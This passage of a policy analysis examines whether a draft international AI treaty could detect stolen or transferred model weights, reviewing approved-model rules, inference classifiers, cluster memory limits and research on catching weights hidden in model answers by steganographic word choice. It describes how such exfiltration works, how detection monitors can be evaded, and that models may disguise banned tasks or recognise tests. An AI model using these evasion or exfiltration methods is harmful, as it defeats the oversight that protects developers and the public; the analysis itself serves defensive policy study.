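Barnett thinks it "very likely" that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. He bases this on the size of today's top open models. A dangerous model might be larger, but it would have to be much larger to need a cluster above the draft's original limit. The 107 H20s that fit under the speed limit have enough memory for about 5 trillion weights at two bytes each, ten times as many as the model in the earlier examples. Barnett's claim therefore looks sound for a single copy of the model.

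How much harm a single copy could do depends on what it is used for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, where testing takes more chips. Someone using a stolen model for AI research could make progress on a small cluster but would probably need a much larger one to train a successor. A weapons project that needs only the model's advice would not need the larger cluster.

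Barnett's conclusion that prevention costs far less than containment is therefore convincing, though he doesn't estimate either cost. But the conclusion doesn't help governments once a dangerous model exists, when they would need to add checks that a treaty based on counting chips lacks.

### Allowing only approved models

One option is to let declared chips run only approved models. Scher includes this among 28 ways of enforcing a ban on certain AI research. The rule could list the permitted models, list the prohibited ones, or permit every model below a certain size.

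A list of prohibited models would detect a copied model only if the verifier already knew which model somebody had taken. Even then, the holder could evade the list by changing one weight, which would give the copy a new hash. With a list of permitted models, any unlisted weights would raise an alarm, even if nobody had reported a theft. Scher also leans towards a permitted list, but for a different reason, which is that nobody can reliably show that a model is incapable of banned research.

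Even a list of permitted models wouldn't reveal a stolen copy of an approved model. If the developer runs the model legally, a thief can truthfully declare that he is running a listed model. To catch the theft, the list would have to specify who may run each model. Scher doesn't propose this, because he is concerned with what models can do, regardless of who holds them.

The operator would also have to prove which model its chips were running. Besides re-running sampled answers, it could run the model in a sealed part of the chip that accepts only code approved by both sides. According to MIRI's *Summary: Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development* (2026), inspectors could then check that the weights in use are the same ones they tested. This would expose an operator that submitted a weaker model for testing than the one it runs. Simple versions of this method should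 be available soon, but current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

Cryptographic proofs are another possibility, and they are getting faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for cloud customers to check which model produced an answer. Existing proof systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. The new method takes milliseconds, although its proofs are somewhat larger. Its security depends on dissimilar models leaving different traces as they compute, so it might not distinguish a permitted model from a slightly altered copy.

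Scher gives two reasons for caution. AI companies keep much of their hardware and software secret, which makes it harder for a chip to produce proof of what it is running. The closest precedent, digital rights management technology, has a poor record of stopping people from playing pirated films and music.

### Classifying the content of inference

A verifier could also examine what a model is doing. Many developers already use classifiers to look for prohibited uses of their services. Scher suggests applying similar classifiers to all inference on monitored chips. They would scan the prompts, the outputs and the model's use of tools, and alert a human only if they detected banned research. Barnett suggests looking for work on biological weapons too.

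Scher expects that adding AI research to the uses classifiers already detect would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the classifiers checked all the work would be much harder. Users, or the model itself, could also disguise a banned task as a permitted one, much as people already get around chatbots' safeguards.

A classifier responds to the task, whichever model performs it. If a state used a stolen model at a declared site to design a biological weapon, the classifier might raise an alarm, but it would do the same if the model were the state's own. If the state used the stolen model only to translate intercepted messages or write ordinary software, nothing would look unusual. Classifiers could therefore limit the harm from a copied model without revealing that anyone had one.

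Approved-model rules and content checks work only on monitored chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for enforcing research restrictions. Such data centres would matter more if models could do AI research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any human experts.

### Limiting memory in unmonitored clusters

For clusters outside declared sites, Rahman recommends a registration threshold based on memory as well as speed. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, however slow its chips were. MIRI added this threshold to the draft agreement's definition of a covered cluster before Rahman's paper appeared, as it announced in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026).

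The limit targets training runs spread over many small sites. Fifty of NVIDIA's older A100 chips are slightly slower in total than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. The new limit would shrink the largest model that one unregistered cluster could train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many clusters to train an equally good model. Rahman estimates that a secret run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more, although MIRI said in its earlier announcement that the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model would nearly double.

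Neither publication considers copied models, but the limit would affect them too. The comparison below uses the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples.

| One unmonitored cluster | Speed limit only (107 H20s) | Speed and memory limits (16 H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10.3 TB | 1.28 TB |
| Full copies | 10 | 1 |
| Copies compressed to four bits per weight | 41 | 5 |
| Enough memory to retrain every weight | Yes | No |

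The memory limit would make it harder to modify a copied model extensively, but a single cluster within the limit could still run it. A limit low enough to prevent even a compressed copy from running would also cover standard servers with eight H100s, which Rahman wants to keep exempt so that the rule places little burden on ordinary users. The limit also doesn't help inspectors find anyone who ignores it. Rahman rates its effectiveness as medium against both states and other groups.

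### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Checks at the original developer's servers could reveal a theft while it was happening. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server that runs a model for customers. The attacker hides the weights in the model's answers, for example by choosing between two almost equally likely words to signal a 0 or a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. The developer can't close this channel without shutting down the service.

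To detect the leak, a gateway records every prompt, its answer and the random seed used. A separate server re-runs a random sample of the prompts and uses the same kind of token check as DiFR. Suspicious tokens trigger an investigation. To avoid detection, the attacker can encode the message only in the small variations that rounding also causes.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, it reduced the information an attacker could send undetected to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount. If the server sent 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day, stealing a 1,000-gigabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. By the same arithmetic, stealing a copy compressed to 250 gigabytes would take about 50 days. The paper gives the false alarm rate as 1 per cent in the abstract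 but 0.01 per cent in the main text.

A later test found that such a check needs careful handling. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, turned the earlier rules into a simple alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous. On all four models tested, this alarm missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seeds, and it went off in every honest sequence of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so the test shows a weakness in one way of using their method. (Warr, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, is an author of both papers.)

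Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence across answers. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 per cent if the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration. The method detected every leak by an attacker without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seeds is harder to catch. On one Qwen model, the method detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every sequence, typically after 85 answers. On another, it missed a slightly faster leak of 0.030 bits per token in every sequence of 250 answers, though longer monitoring might have caught it.

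At 0.030 bits per token, sending a terabyte takes about 260 trillion tokens. A pod producing 40,000 tokens a second, like the one in the earlier bandwidth example, would need more than 200 years. An attacker who controlled 1,000 such pods would need about eleven weeks. The check therefore protects well against an attacker who has taken over a few servers, but much less well against one who controls a large part of the developer's system.

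MIRI's *Summary: TGT's 2026 ICML Papers* describes a method by Cankaya that reproduces a model's outputs exactly, even on different hardware. Checking outputs this way would leave attackers less variation in which to hide data. But they could bypass the check entirely through side channels, stolen hardware or uploads from a developer's laptop, which Rinberg and colleagues do not cover.

An alarm at the developer's servers also wouldn't show who received the weights. A treaty could use such alarms only if it required developers to run the check and report the results. Inspectors could then compare the stolen model with models at other parties' declared sites.

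### When the owner is the supplier

The check at the source works against theft because the owner wants to prevent theft. Rinberg and colleagues assume an honest verification server, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and a random sample that the attacker can't predict. A willing supplier controls all three. It could switch off the check, delete the alarms or hand over the weights on a portable drive, so a clean log would be very weak evidence that it hadn't transferred the model.

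To detect a deliberate transfer at the source, a treaty would have to restrict transfers, bind the supplier and let someone else monitor the supplier. The 2025 draft has no rule on transferring weights. Scher mentions the Wassenaar Arrangement as a possible model for such a rule. States use it to coordinate export controls, and in 2013 they added "intrusion software" to its list. But such controls rely on governments to police their own exporters, so they are of little use if a government is the supplier.

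Outside monitors could watch the supplier's network connections. MIRI's summary of its workshop papers describes a device by Cankaya and colleagues that taps every cable into and out of a data centre. The device removes possible hidden channels and sends hashes of the traffic to a verifier off site. The verifier can't read the data, but can later ask the owner to send the same inputs again and check that the hashes match. This would make it riskier to send weights over the network under a false description. It would not detect someone carrying out a drive, so inspectors would also have to search people and equipment leaving every site that holds a copy of the weights. Neither measure would catch copies that left before the treaty took effect.

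Checks on the recipient are useful after a theft or a transfer because they don't depend on the supplier's honesty. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that a party's known training and research can't explain. A state that had declared little training but had a frontier model would stand out, however it got the model. But inspectors can test only the models they can access. Scher also regards a surprising result only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can accurately predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model.

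### A treaty that comes first

The draft's designers can reply that if the treaty takes effect before anyone trains a dangerous model, a thief could steal only models that the treaty already permits as safe enough to run. The theft would still hurt the developer, but it wouldn't defeat the treaty's purpose. Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when training will produce dangerous abilities, and because controls on inference would be more intrusive than controls on training.

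This is a good reply, but it requires every model that exists when the treaty takes effect to remain safe after any fine-tuning below 10^22 FLOP, possibly for decades. Having no obviously dangerous model on that day isn't enough, because by Barnett's definition a model is already dangerous if somebody could modify it to become so, and the draft doesn't require parties to report post-training below that amount.

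Barnett writes that current models are not catastrophically dangerous, but nobody can yet test this conclusively. According to MIRI's summary on verification mechanisms, models in 2026 are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

Scher's own forecast is the most serious problem for the designers' reply. He wrote in 2026 that frontier companies were working to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. Humans were still important to that work, but he expects their role to shrink substantially within several years. He thinks AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research and development, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Such systems would seem to meet Barnett's definition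 of catastrophically dangerous. If Scher is right, the agreement he helped to draft would come too late to prevent the first dangerous models, and its failure to detect copied models would become a serious weakness.

Scher also suggests rules to keep new models from learning to do AI research, such as limiting computer code to 5 per cent of the training data. These rules would not affect models that already existed.

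The timetable is also tight. The draft estimates that adequate monitoring functions inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and talks between the United States and China had not reached verification by late 2026. A treaty that relied on inspectors could start sooner, but announcing a ban in advance might encourage developers to finish their largest training runs before it began.

Barnett sees no clear point of no return and recommends acting before the danger is certain. Among other measures, he wants governments to require AI developers to report their models' capabilities, and to exchange this information with other countries. Without these reports, a dangerous model could exist before officials knew about it, and negotiators might design a treaty around training when they already needed to control inference.
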